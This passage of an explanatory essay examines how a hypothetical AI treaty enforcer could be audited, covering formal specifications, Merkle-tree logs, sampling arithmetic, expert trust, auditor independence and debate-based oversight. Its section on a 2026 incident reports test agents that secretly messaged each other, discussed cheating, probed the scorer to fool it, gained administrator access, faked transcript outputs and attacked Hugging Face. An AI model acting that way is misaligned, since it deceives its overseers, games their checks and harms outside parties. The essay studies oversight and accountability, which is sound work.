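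The arrow means that if the enforcer shuts down a site, a prohibited run is under way there at that moment. The member states want this guarantee, but nobody can prove it by studying the program alone, because the run would take place in a distant data centre and the program receives only signals from it. The authority could complete the proof by assuming that the signals and the enforcer's reading of them are always right. The checker would accept this, but the assumption would rule out the mistake that the small state is complaining about.

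A second attempt uses only things that the program can observe:

Shutdown(*s*, *t*) → Estimate(*s*, *t*) ≥ 0.95 and Approved(*s*, *t*).

Here Estimate is the probability of a breach that the enforcer calculates, and Approved means the program has received a valid electronic signature from an officer on duty. The methods used on seL4 could plausibly prove that the ordinary code around a learned model meets a condition like this, without explaining the model itself. But the enforcer could meet the condition and still shut down the weather model. Even if its estimates were accurate on average, one in 20 of the shutdowns made at an estimate of exactly 95 percent would stop an innocent run. The proof also wouldn't show whether the officer had looked at the evidence before signing.

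Each word of the original promise loses something in translation.

| Word | What a formal version could cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Every state that the modelled program can reach | Faulty hardware, and new versions until somebody proves them again |
| Acts | Sending a shutdown command | Asking a power company to cut supply, or passing a finding to a rival state |
| Outside | An estimate below the threshold, or no signature | A high estimate that is wrong |
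| Its mandate | A fixed list of sites and conditions | Words such as "prohibited" or "proportionate", which courts interpret case by case |

The promise is also one-sided, because an enforcer that never did anything would keep it, just as the empty list satisfies the rule about sorting. Member states would also want a guarantee that the enforcer stops the runs it should. This is even harder to formalise because it depends on detecting runs that somebody is trying to hide.

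No checker can establish whether the authority has translated the treaty correctly into a formal specification. De Millo and his colleagues pointed out in 1979 that the requirements for a program start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must be informal too. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program can remove the ambiguity from every possible mathematical text. People can still translate a particular sentence well, but treaties are usually vaguer than mathematics, sometimes because the negotiators could agree only on a vague word. Whoever wrote the formal specification would have to settle the disagreement that the word had covered up, and would in effect be deciding what the treaty meant.

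Judging the result takes both a treaty lawyer, who knows how a court might read "prohibited", and a proof engineer, who can follow the notation. A large state could hire both. A small state might do better to supply difficult cases, such as a weather model that uses as many chips as a prohibited run, and ask whether the specification would allow a shutdown. It could do this without reading the notation, but it would need an engineer it trusted to work out the answer.

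Even that engineer might not see the whole specification, because the authority has a reason to hide details such as the real threshold from developers planning secret runs. Brazil's glass room suggests a compromise in which approved reviewers read the secret parts on the authority's premises. Someone would have to decide whom to approve, and the reviewers would need far more than two days. They would also have to return whenever the enforcer changed substantially. When the seL4 team added several large features to their kernel, proving it correct again took one and a half to two person-years.

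## Who could make sense of its logs?

The small state needs the log to find out what the enforcer did on the night it shut down the weather model. Its officials would first ask whether the log is complete, since the enforcer may have done things it never recorded, and whether anyone has altered the entries since. Even if the log passes both checks, they still have to work out what the entries mean.

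Computers can detect alterations to a log very easily. Showing that the log is complete is harder, and establishing what it means is hardest, because an entry rarely makes sense to someone who doesn't know its context.

### Detecting alterations

Web browsers use certificates to tell real websites from impostors. A certificate is a signed statement that links a website's name to an encryption key, and hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue one. An intruder who breaks into an authority can impersonate other people's websites. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logs, reports that an attack on one authority, DigiNotar, produced hundreds of rogue certificates. Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed, records certificates in public logs so that a website's owner, such as a bank, can notice one it never asked for.

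*Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) explains that the operator of a log keeps the certificates in a Merkle tree, in order of arrival. The tree consists of hashes, short fingerprints like those reviewers use to compare binaries. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The operator then signs and publishes the root, which would change if any entry were changed.

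Suppose that a log has eight entries and a reader wants to check that entry 3 is among them. She computes its hash, *h*₃, from her own copy. The operator sends her three more hashes: *h*₄, the joint hash *h*₁₂ of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash *h*₅₆₇₈ of the last four entries. If *H* is the hash function, she computes

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄),

*h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄),

root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈).

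If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log. Nobody could feasibly invent three hashes that lead from a false entry to the same root.

Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash. An enforcer that recorded its assessment of 2,000 data centres once a minute would make about a billion entries a year. Since log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9, the small state could check any one of those entries with about 30 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes each, the hashes would take up less than a kilobyte, and a laptop could do the calculation in well under a second.

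A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in last month's log, unchanged and in the same order. An official who has kept last month's root can therefore tell whether the authority has since deleted or rewritten an older entry.

But the authority could keep two logs and show a different one to each reader. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) points out that these proofs have limited value if everybody sees a different but valid version. Readers have to compare the roots they receive. The small state could do this every day with a few other members, preferably including one that dislikes the authority and is unlikely to help it cheat.

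### Entries that never reach the log

A Merkle tree protects only what somebody has put into it. Certificate Transparency addresses this through the browser, which rejects any certificate that lacks a signed timestamp from a log, so an authority can't skip the log and still issue a certificate that browsers will accept.

The enforcer could work similarly. Each data centre could have a switch that ignores a shutdown command unless it comes with a receipt from the log. This would prevent unrecorded shutdowns, except where the authority asked a power company to cut the supply. The switch would not reveal evidence the enforcer had seen but left out of the log, or suspicious sites it had decided to ignore.

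Certificates are also unusually easy to interpret. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it only has to compare that list with the certificates logged for its site. Even so, website owners who wanted to do this themselves would have to download the logs in full. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* suggests that third-party monitors, which anyone can run, arose because this is difficult. These services search the logs and email customers when a new certificate appears for their site.

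Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared five monitors with 88 public logs, using about three million certificates, and reported that the monitors frequently failed to return all the certificates for a website. A fraudulent certificate could therefore be in a public log without its victim finding out. Ayer (2023) disputes the method in *Reliability of Monitors*. He runs one of the monitors, Cert Spotter, and says the researchers were misusing it. He has an interest in defending Cert Spotter, but he also knows how it works.

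Later work doesn't depend on settling that dispute. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose "watchers", which send the same searches to several monitors and compare the results. In a 52-day trial with six monitors and about 6,000 websites, a prototype found 14 potential faults in how the monitors were designed or built. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes tests, based on receipts, for a customer who discovers a rogue certificate after the monitor they hired raised no alarm. The tests would let the customer show that the monitor was at fault.

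A log of the enforcer's decisions would be much harder to monitor. The small state knows that its machines were running a weather model, so it can recognise the shutdown as a mistake, but it can't find the cause by comparing two lists.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could break into software. Each agent, a running copy of a model with its own tools, was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat on the test. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

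Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents at work | Message board | Where it left them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Unable to draw confident conclusions |
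| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All entries | Found that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All entries | Had most of the activity, and found that agents had faked some of it |

The board had far more entries than messages because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. At 30 seconds an item, reading all 70,000 messages and files once would take about 583 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. Thirty seconds is also an optimistic estimate, because METR found messages hard to understand without knowing what the agents had been doing. One request that METR reproduces is an unbroken line of capital letters, agent names and abbreviations.

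The transcripts supplied that context, but they were often many millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Even if each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300.

The three researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that they were often unreliable. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only partly check.

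### Were the records complete and genuine?

To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On their second visit, they found it for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later found the writers of six of the 15, and a larger check of its own suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. OpenAI then supplied many more transcripts.

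On the third visit, the researchers' AI agents traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a probable writer. METR concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample supports this, because if outsiders had written 5 percent of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs only about 4 percent of the time. But some transcripts had gaps, so METR thinks it saw only a little over 90 percent of the activity.

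This test can't detect messages that were missing from the board. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it believes they did so much less. Agents could also have deleted messages, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that they made important changes but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had kept the board in a Merkle tree and sent the root to an outsider every hour, METR could have checked for later changes.

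A Merkle tree would not have exposed the transcripts that agents falsified. Some agents took over the part of the system that ran their commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. METR found clear evidence of such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its collection. All of them were small and easy to spot, but a more careful fake would be harder to find.

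OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts it read. The two accounts could both be true if some outputs were already false when the system recorded them and nobody changed the log afterwards. The log would then have passed every integrity check and still been wrong. The enforcer's log would have the same weakness if the owner of a data centre tampered with the sensors that feed it.

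### One set of events, several readings

Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents helped the company reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack commands in the log, so it used an open model on its own computers. Hugging Face then knew in detail what the attacker had done, but still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

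The answer came from combining two companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files its agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The small state could similarly prepare for a dispute by keeping its own record of what its machines were running and what signals they gave off. Its officials could then compare that record with the enforcer's entry for the same minute.

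The readers also disagreed about why the agents attacked. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. OpenAI describes their aim in much the same way. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems, which fits either explanation. OpenAI also had the reasoning and still differed from METR, so more data doesn't always settle what a record means.

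A reader can also understand a record but miss its importance. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff followed up an alert and found agents using the package store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't appreciate at the time what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes this period in its account of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

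METR's investigation left large questions open, partly because its scope was limited. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the data the researchers read came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months.

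The enforcer's log might be easier to read than these records, because its designers could choose a fixed format that gives a clear reason for each decision. The agents invented their own shorthand as they went, and some were trying to deceive a grader. But even a clear and consistent entry might not explain a learned model's estimate.

### How far a sample goes

Instead of reading everything, a reader could take a random sample. The formula for *n* independent readers, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that *n* random draws include at least one bad entry, where *p* is now the share of entries that are bad. For this to reach 95 percent,

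*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

When one entry in 10,000 is bad, the reader needs about 30,000 draws. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours. (Skipping entries she has already read helps a little in a small collection. With seven bad messages among 70,000, she would still need to read about 24,400, more than a third of them.) If she recognises a bad entry only half the time, she needs twice as many draws.

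A sample of 100 messages was enough for METR because it was estimating how much was missing, and an error of a few percent didn't matter. If one entry in 10,000 were bad, a sample of that size would have only a 1 percent chance of including a bad entry.

The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the log. A sample of 30,000 works as well for a billion entries as for a million, provided that the same share is bad. But if that share is one in 10,000, a log of a billion entries contains 100,000 bad ones. The small state is worried about a single wrongful shutdown, which a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly miss.

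The authority should therefore list shutdowns separately. There would presumably be few enough for someone to read every one, and the receipts at the data centres would help show that none was missing. Sampling suits the far more numerous entries in which the enforcer decided to do nothing. But 30 seconds at a desk isn't enough to judge those, because an entry that records no sign of a breach looks the same whether the site was innocent or had hidden a prohibited run. Somebody would have to inspect the site. About 300 random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden run if 1 percent of sites had one and the inspectors always recognised it. If only one site in 10,000 had one, inspectors would have to visit nearly all of them for the same chance.

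### States that receive the same data

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions has given states some experience of sharing technical records among unequal members. It has not entered into force, but an organisation in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as radioactive particles and gases. The organisation's data centre sends the raw data and its own analyses to any member that wants them.

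The treaty leaves each state, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so a state needs someone who can tell an explosion from an earthquake. One method compares the waves that travel through the earth with those that travel along its surface, since an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size. A country with a good seismological institute can do this itself, but another country with the same right to the data may have nobody to analyse it.

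More than a hundred states have named a national data centre to receive the material, but these range from large technical agencies to offices with very few staff. The organisation offers training, equipment and a free software package known as "NDC in a box". A member can also ask the Vienna centre for expert help in identifying the source of a particular event. The treaty requires the centre to provide this free of charge as long as the effort is reasonable.

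All of this help would benefit the small state, but less than it benefits a member of the test-ban treaty, for two reasons. First, seismologists all over the world have their own instruments, so a state can compare the Vienna data with records from elsewhere, but few outsiders would have sensors inside other countries' data centres. Second, the Vienna analysts are usually examining an event that another country caused, and they have little reason to prefer one answer. If the enforcer's staff explained the log entry for the weather model, they would be judging their own mistake, so the state would need free analysis from someone who doesn't work for the authority.

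## Can outsiders rely on experts to read for them?

If the small state can't read the log or the specification itself, it could rely on an intermediary, a person or body that reads a disclosure for others and passes on a judgement. Researchers disagree about whether intermediaries need disclosure laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that a reliable intermediary is a much better substitute for such a law and can work without one. Fung and colleagues think the two work together. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors often want to find information and publish it, but only a government can force organisations to hand it over or make them all report the same facts in the same format.

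Whether outsiders can rely on experts depends on how much the experts can learn without the owner's cooperation. The magazine Consumer Reports ranks products by safety and performance, and it can buy a toaster and test it without the manufacturer's help. Environmental groups rank factories by their toxic releases and let people search the results by postcode, but they depend on figures that the factories had to report.

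The enforcer is much more like the factory. A state could test it a little from outside by running an unusual but permitted computation to see whether the enforcer reacts. But this would risk another shutdown and wouldn't reveal the reason for a shutdown. The authority holds the only copies of the log, the threshold for action and the program that was running that night. Fung and colleagues are right on this point, because an intermediary could do very little unless somebody made the authority release its records.

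The authority wouldn't have to release them to everyone, though. A financial auditor reads a company's private books and publishes only an opinion on its accounts, and an auditor of the enforcer could work the same way. This would hide the threshold from developers planning secret runs. It would also shut out the journalists, academics and non-profits that Shen and colleagues want AI disclosure laws to equip, and it would leave the small state depending on an opinion it couldn't check.

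### Believing what you can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word, even when a layperson cannot carry out the expert's inquiry, judge the evidence it produced, or even understand that evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because people who tried to work everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

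Suppose an auditor tells a minister in the small state that the enforcer kept to its mandate. In Hardwig's terms, the minister has good reasons to believe that the auditor has good reasons to believe it. The minister's reasons are facts about the auditor, such as her training and the work she has done, and are not themselves evidence about the enforcer. The minister could ask another expert to vouch for the auditor, but that only adds a link to the chain. The belief is well founded only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence.

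Officials without any technical knowledge can ask what each person in the chain examined for themselves. The minister may trust an adviser, who trusts the auditor, who trusts an engineer. The minister's belief has a proper basis if the engineer read the specification and ran the enforcer's code. But if the engineer worked from a summary that the authority supplied, the minister is still trusting the authority.

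Hardwig also holds that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than a layperson's. That is plausible when the expert is honest, but a layperson's suspicion could be a better guide than an expert paid to reassure people. Hardwig offers little help to someone faced with experts who disagree, and calls identifying the best ones an "often excruciating practical problem".

### Two auditors who disagree

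The small state could easily face that problem. Suppose that the authority's auditor blames the shutdown on a faulty sensor and calls it a rare accident. The state hires its own auditor, who reports that the enforcer regularly mistakes weather models for forbidden runs. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts:

1. The arguments they give for their own view and against their rival's.
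2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. What other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Officials won't be able to follow all the arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. A claim about how the learned model combines its signals is esoteric to the officials, but they could check a claim that engineers replaced the sensor the next morning. They can also watch how the auditors respond to each other's objections. If the state's auditor answers every objection and the authority's auditor never answers hers, Goldman would treat that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she knows more. He puts less weight on quick and fluent answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. The officials would learn little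 from two separate reports, so they should ask the auditors to reply to each other.

Qualifications help only if they are relevant to the question. A certificate in computer security would be evidence that an auditor can review code, but not that she can tell a weather model from a training run.

Counting experts is riskier than it looks. Let *H* be the claim that the enforcer handles weather models correctly, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that two auditors, X and Y, endorse it. The probability calculus gives the strength of their joint evidence as

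[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

Suppose auditor X would endorse the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent if it were false. The first bracket is then 3, and an official who started at even odds should become 75 percent confident. If auditor Y is equally reliable and works independently, the second bracket is also 3, the total is 9, and the official should be 90 percent confident. But if Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and the official should stay at 75 percent, even if ten more auditors do the same.

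Goldman shows that a second expert's opinion can be worthless as extra evidence even when that expert often disagrees with the first. Suppose the second expert agrees with the first 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The ratio of those two probabilities is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the agreement adds no evidence. An additional auditor helps only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. They could do this by making separate measurements, or by starting from the first expert's report and testing objections it had not considered. Officials should therefore give little weight to several firms that all relied on the authority's summary, and more to one that examined the machines.

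A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might exist because companies paid for studies of more promising drugs, but it is large enough to warrant caution. In the weather model case, each auditor works for one side of the dispute, so the officials would have a reason to discount both.

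Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because outsiders can sometimes check an expert's claim later even if they can't when it is made. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. The state's auditor has made a claim of this kind, and if the authority agreed to a trial, the state could test it by running ten more weather models and counting how many the enforcer flagged. Member states could also plant known faults in a copy of the enforcer and see which auditor found more of them.

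Such tests take time, and at the start nobody would have a record of auditing enforcers. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", since novices sometimes can't get the evidence they need. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more sceptical that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing experts in this way. The small state's officials are at least better placed than the juror in Goldman's example, who has to decide between expert witnesses without being able to investigate them. The officials can demand a trial of the enforcer, if the authority has to grant one.

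### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent auditor may still have a reason to keep quiet. O'Neill recalls a joke that a manager's idea of a good auditor is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". A company that can choose its own auditor can look for one like that.

The best evidence about this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to report on their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own. In a paper published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year field experiment that changed these rules for some of the plants. The sample had 473 plants, and a control group continued under the old system. For the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

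- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors in the control group systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

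Because of the random assignment, we can be fairly confident that the new rules caused these changes. It is harder to tell which rule mattered most, since the treatment plants got nearly all of them together. An authority that copied only the central pool, for instance, might not get the same result.

The plants also had a regulator that could act on a bad report, and the enforcer might not have one. The other big difference is that a second team can hold a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first team's. A second team could check parts of an enforcer audit in a similar way, by recompiling the code or comparing the list of shutdowns with the data centres' own records. But it couldn't measure whether the specification is faithful to the treaty, so if the two teams disagreed about that, there would be no correct reading to settle it.

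Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the danger of letting an organization choose its own assessor. Agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and their top rating, triple-A, is meant for the safest debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. By the 2000s, the banks that bundled home loans into securities were paying the agencies to rate those securities, and a bank could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

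Investors had relied heavily on these ratings, and so had regulators, who had written them into rules about what banks and pension funds could hold. The ratings were a very successful disclosure in the sense that people routinely used them to make decisions. Having several agencies didn't protect anyone, because the banks chose among them.

Fees were one problem, but the agencies' models also relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, so even an honest agency could have made the same mistake. Random rechecks like those in Gujarat would have caught an agency that misreported the facts about the loans, but nobody could have checked a forecast until borrowers started to default. An auditor who certifies that an enforcer will behave well after its next update is also making a forecast.

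### Who can audit advanced AI now

AI auditing still has some of the features that failed in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of the companies building the most capable AI systems use only public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer lets assessors see more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An outsider who reads the result often can't tell whether somebody softened a bad finding or left it out.

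The assessors include independent organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Even a respected assessor can depend heavily on the developer, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. METR still published conclusions that differed from OpenAI's, but it could only draw them from what it was allowed to see.

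Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts get deep and secure access to an AI company's non-public information, check its claims about safety and security, and publish their conclusions. The experts would examine the internals of models and records of how the company trained them and how it uses its computing power, and they would interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

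Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

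An authority that wanted to prove it wasn't deceiving its member states would therefore need a kind of audit that nobody can yet carry out. A level 2 audit would still help the small state, because the auditors could examine the evidence the enforcer had on the night of the shutdown and ask the duty officer what she looked at before she approved it. An audit of the AI model alone would miss an officer who approved every request without reading it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor judges the whole system by one part.

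They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer apply. If the authority updated the enforcer's model every month, the small state could learn very little from last year's favourable report about the version that shut down its machines.

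To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress established in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Such a body would add another link to Hardwig's chain. That link would be worth adding if the body repeated some of the audits itself, as the agencies in Gujarat did, but much less so if it only checked the auditors' paperwork.

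The paper is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole package. Several of the contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they could benefit from demand for them. That is a reason to want evidence like that from Gujarat before assuming the audits would work, though it doesn't make their account of current practice wrong. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and an appendix covers the risks of letting those companies pay, along with alternatives.

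### What a reading body would need

The member states could write better terms into the treaty before the authority exists, when it can't yet resist them. They might set up a separate body to read the enforcer's records for everyone else. Its independence would depend mostly on funding and appointments. The states could pay into its fund by a fixed formula for several years at a time, so that no government could cut the budget after an unwelcome report. The body would draw audit teams by lot from an approved list, and the authority would have no say in the choice.

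A lottery works only if the list of qualified organisations is long enough. If there were just three in the world, each would expect to deal with the authority again soon and might prefer to stay on friendly terms with it. Their staff might also hope to work for the authority one day.

Random rechecks would help with this. Suppose that an auditor gains *g* from a false favourable report, that a second team rechecks a share *q* of all reports and always spots a false one, and that an auditor who is caught loses *L*. Lying doesn't pay if

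*qL* > *g*, or *L* > *g*/*q*.

If the second team rechecks one report in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. A small organisation may not have that much to lose, even if the body bans it from future work, so the rechecks would have to be more frequent. The formula also underestimates the penalty needed because it assumes that the second team never misses anything and never covers for a colleague.

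The teams would need a right of access that doesn't depend on the authority's goodwill. They should be able to arrive without an invitation, question staff, run the enforcer on cases of their own and compare its log with the data centres' records. The authority would sometimes have good reasons to refuse, for example to protect an intelligence source. The teams should then list each refusal in their report, along with the conclusions it affects, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the audit for a finding of no problems.

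States that distrust the result should be able to send a rival team with the same access. If each team had to answer the other in writing, officials would get the exchange of arguments that Goldman recommends. But rivals have their own motives. Fung and colleagues note that a local environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, and an auditor hired by a developer whose run was stopped would also have a reason to find fault. Small states might also not be able to afford a rival team unless the common fund paid for it.

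Finally, the body would need a duty to publish by a fixed date, whatever the report concludes. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured way to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and the authority could have the same right. They would also let companies and auditors publish a redacted version while boards and, in some cases, regulators see the full one. In a report on the enforcer, someone other than the authority should decide what to remove, since the authority might be tempted to cut anything embarrassing.

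Auditors' reports should include predictions that a non-expert can check later, for instance that the current version of the enforcer will flag fewer than one weather model in 100. States could then count the false alarms over the following year and see which auditors were right. The next time two auditors disagreed, states could compare their track records.

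## Can AI systems do the auditing?

A small state that can't afford a rival team of auditors might be able to afford an AI system that reads the records. AI agents already did most of the reading for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. An AI auditor could go through every entry in the enforcer's log, not just a sample. It could also explain an entry to a minister, or to any citizen who asked, in their own language.

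Some auditing tools are already free. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source program in which AI agents test another AI model across many scenarios. Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models, starting from 111 instructions. The tests brought out deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other problems. A university in the small state could run the same program on the enforcer if the authority gave it access. The university would still have to pay for computing, which cost a great deal in the Hugging Face investigation.

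AI auditors are also easier to test than human ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat a test once they know the answer, whereas researchers can restart an AI agent from the same point many times. So an AI auditor could quickly acquire a track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence about an expert.

But officials who can't check the enforcer probably can't check an AI auditor either. They could ask a second AI auditor to check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. As in Hardwig's chain of experts, the checking has to end with someone who has the evidence.

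How much this matters depends on what the auditor reports. If it reports that the enforcer misread a power signal on the night of the shutdown, and names the log entry, an engineer can look up that entry. If the report is wrong, the state has lost an hour. But if the auditor reports that a billion entries contain no faults, nobody can confirm this without doing the work again, so a clean report is only as reliable as the auditor. The authority will also want to publish clean reports more than any others.

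### Helping a weaker judge

In scalable oversight, a weaker judge supervises a more capable AI system, often with help from AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The debaters don't have to be honest by nature, because each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

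In a debate about the small state's case, one AI system would argue that the shutdown was justified and another that it was a mistake. If the first claimed that the machines' power use matched a prohibited run, the second could point to three hours when it didn't, and the officials would only have to look at those three hours of a huge log.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with it than with a debate. In one of those studies, human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If the authority offered the small state an AI system to explain the log, and nobody supplied an opponent,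 the state's officials would be in the same position as those judges.

A different approach is to train AI systems to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a game between "provers", which write solutions to problems, and a small "verifier", which judges them. Some provers were rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and others for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on the results, and the game began again. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that such games are designed to produce reasoning that is easy to follow more than conclusions that are true. If an enforcement AI explained itself clearly, its mistakes would be easier to catch, but someone would still have to look for them.

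### When the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be and still succeed. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* in some game and the system it oversees has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

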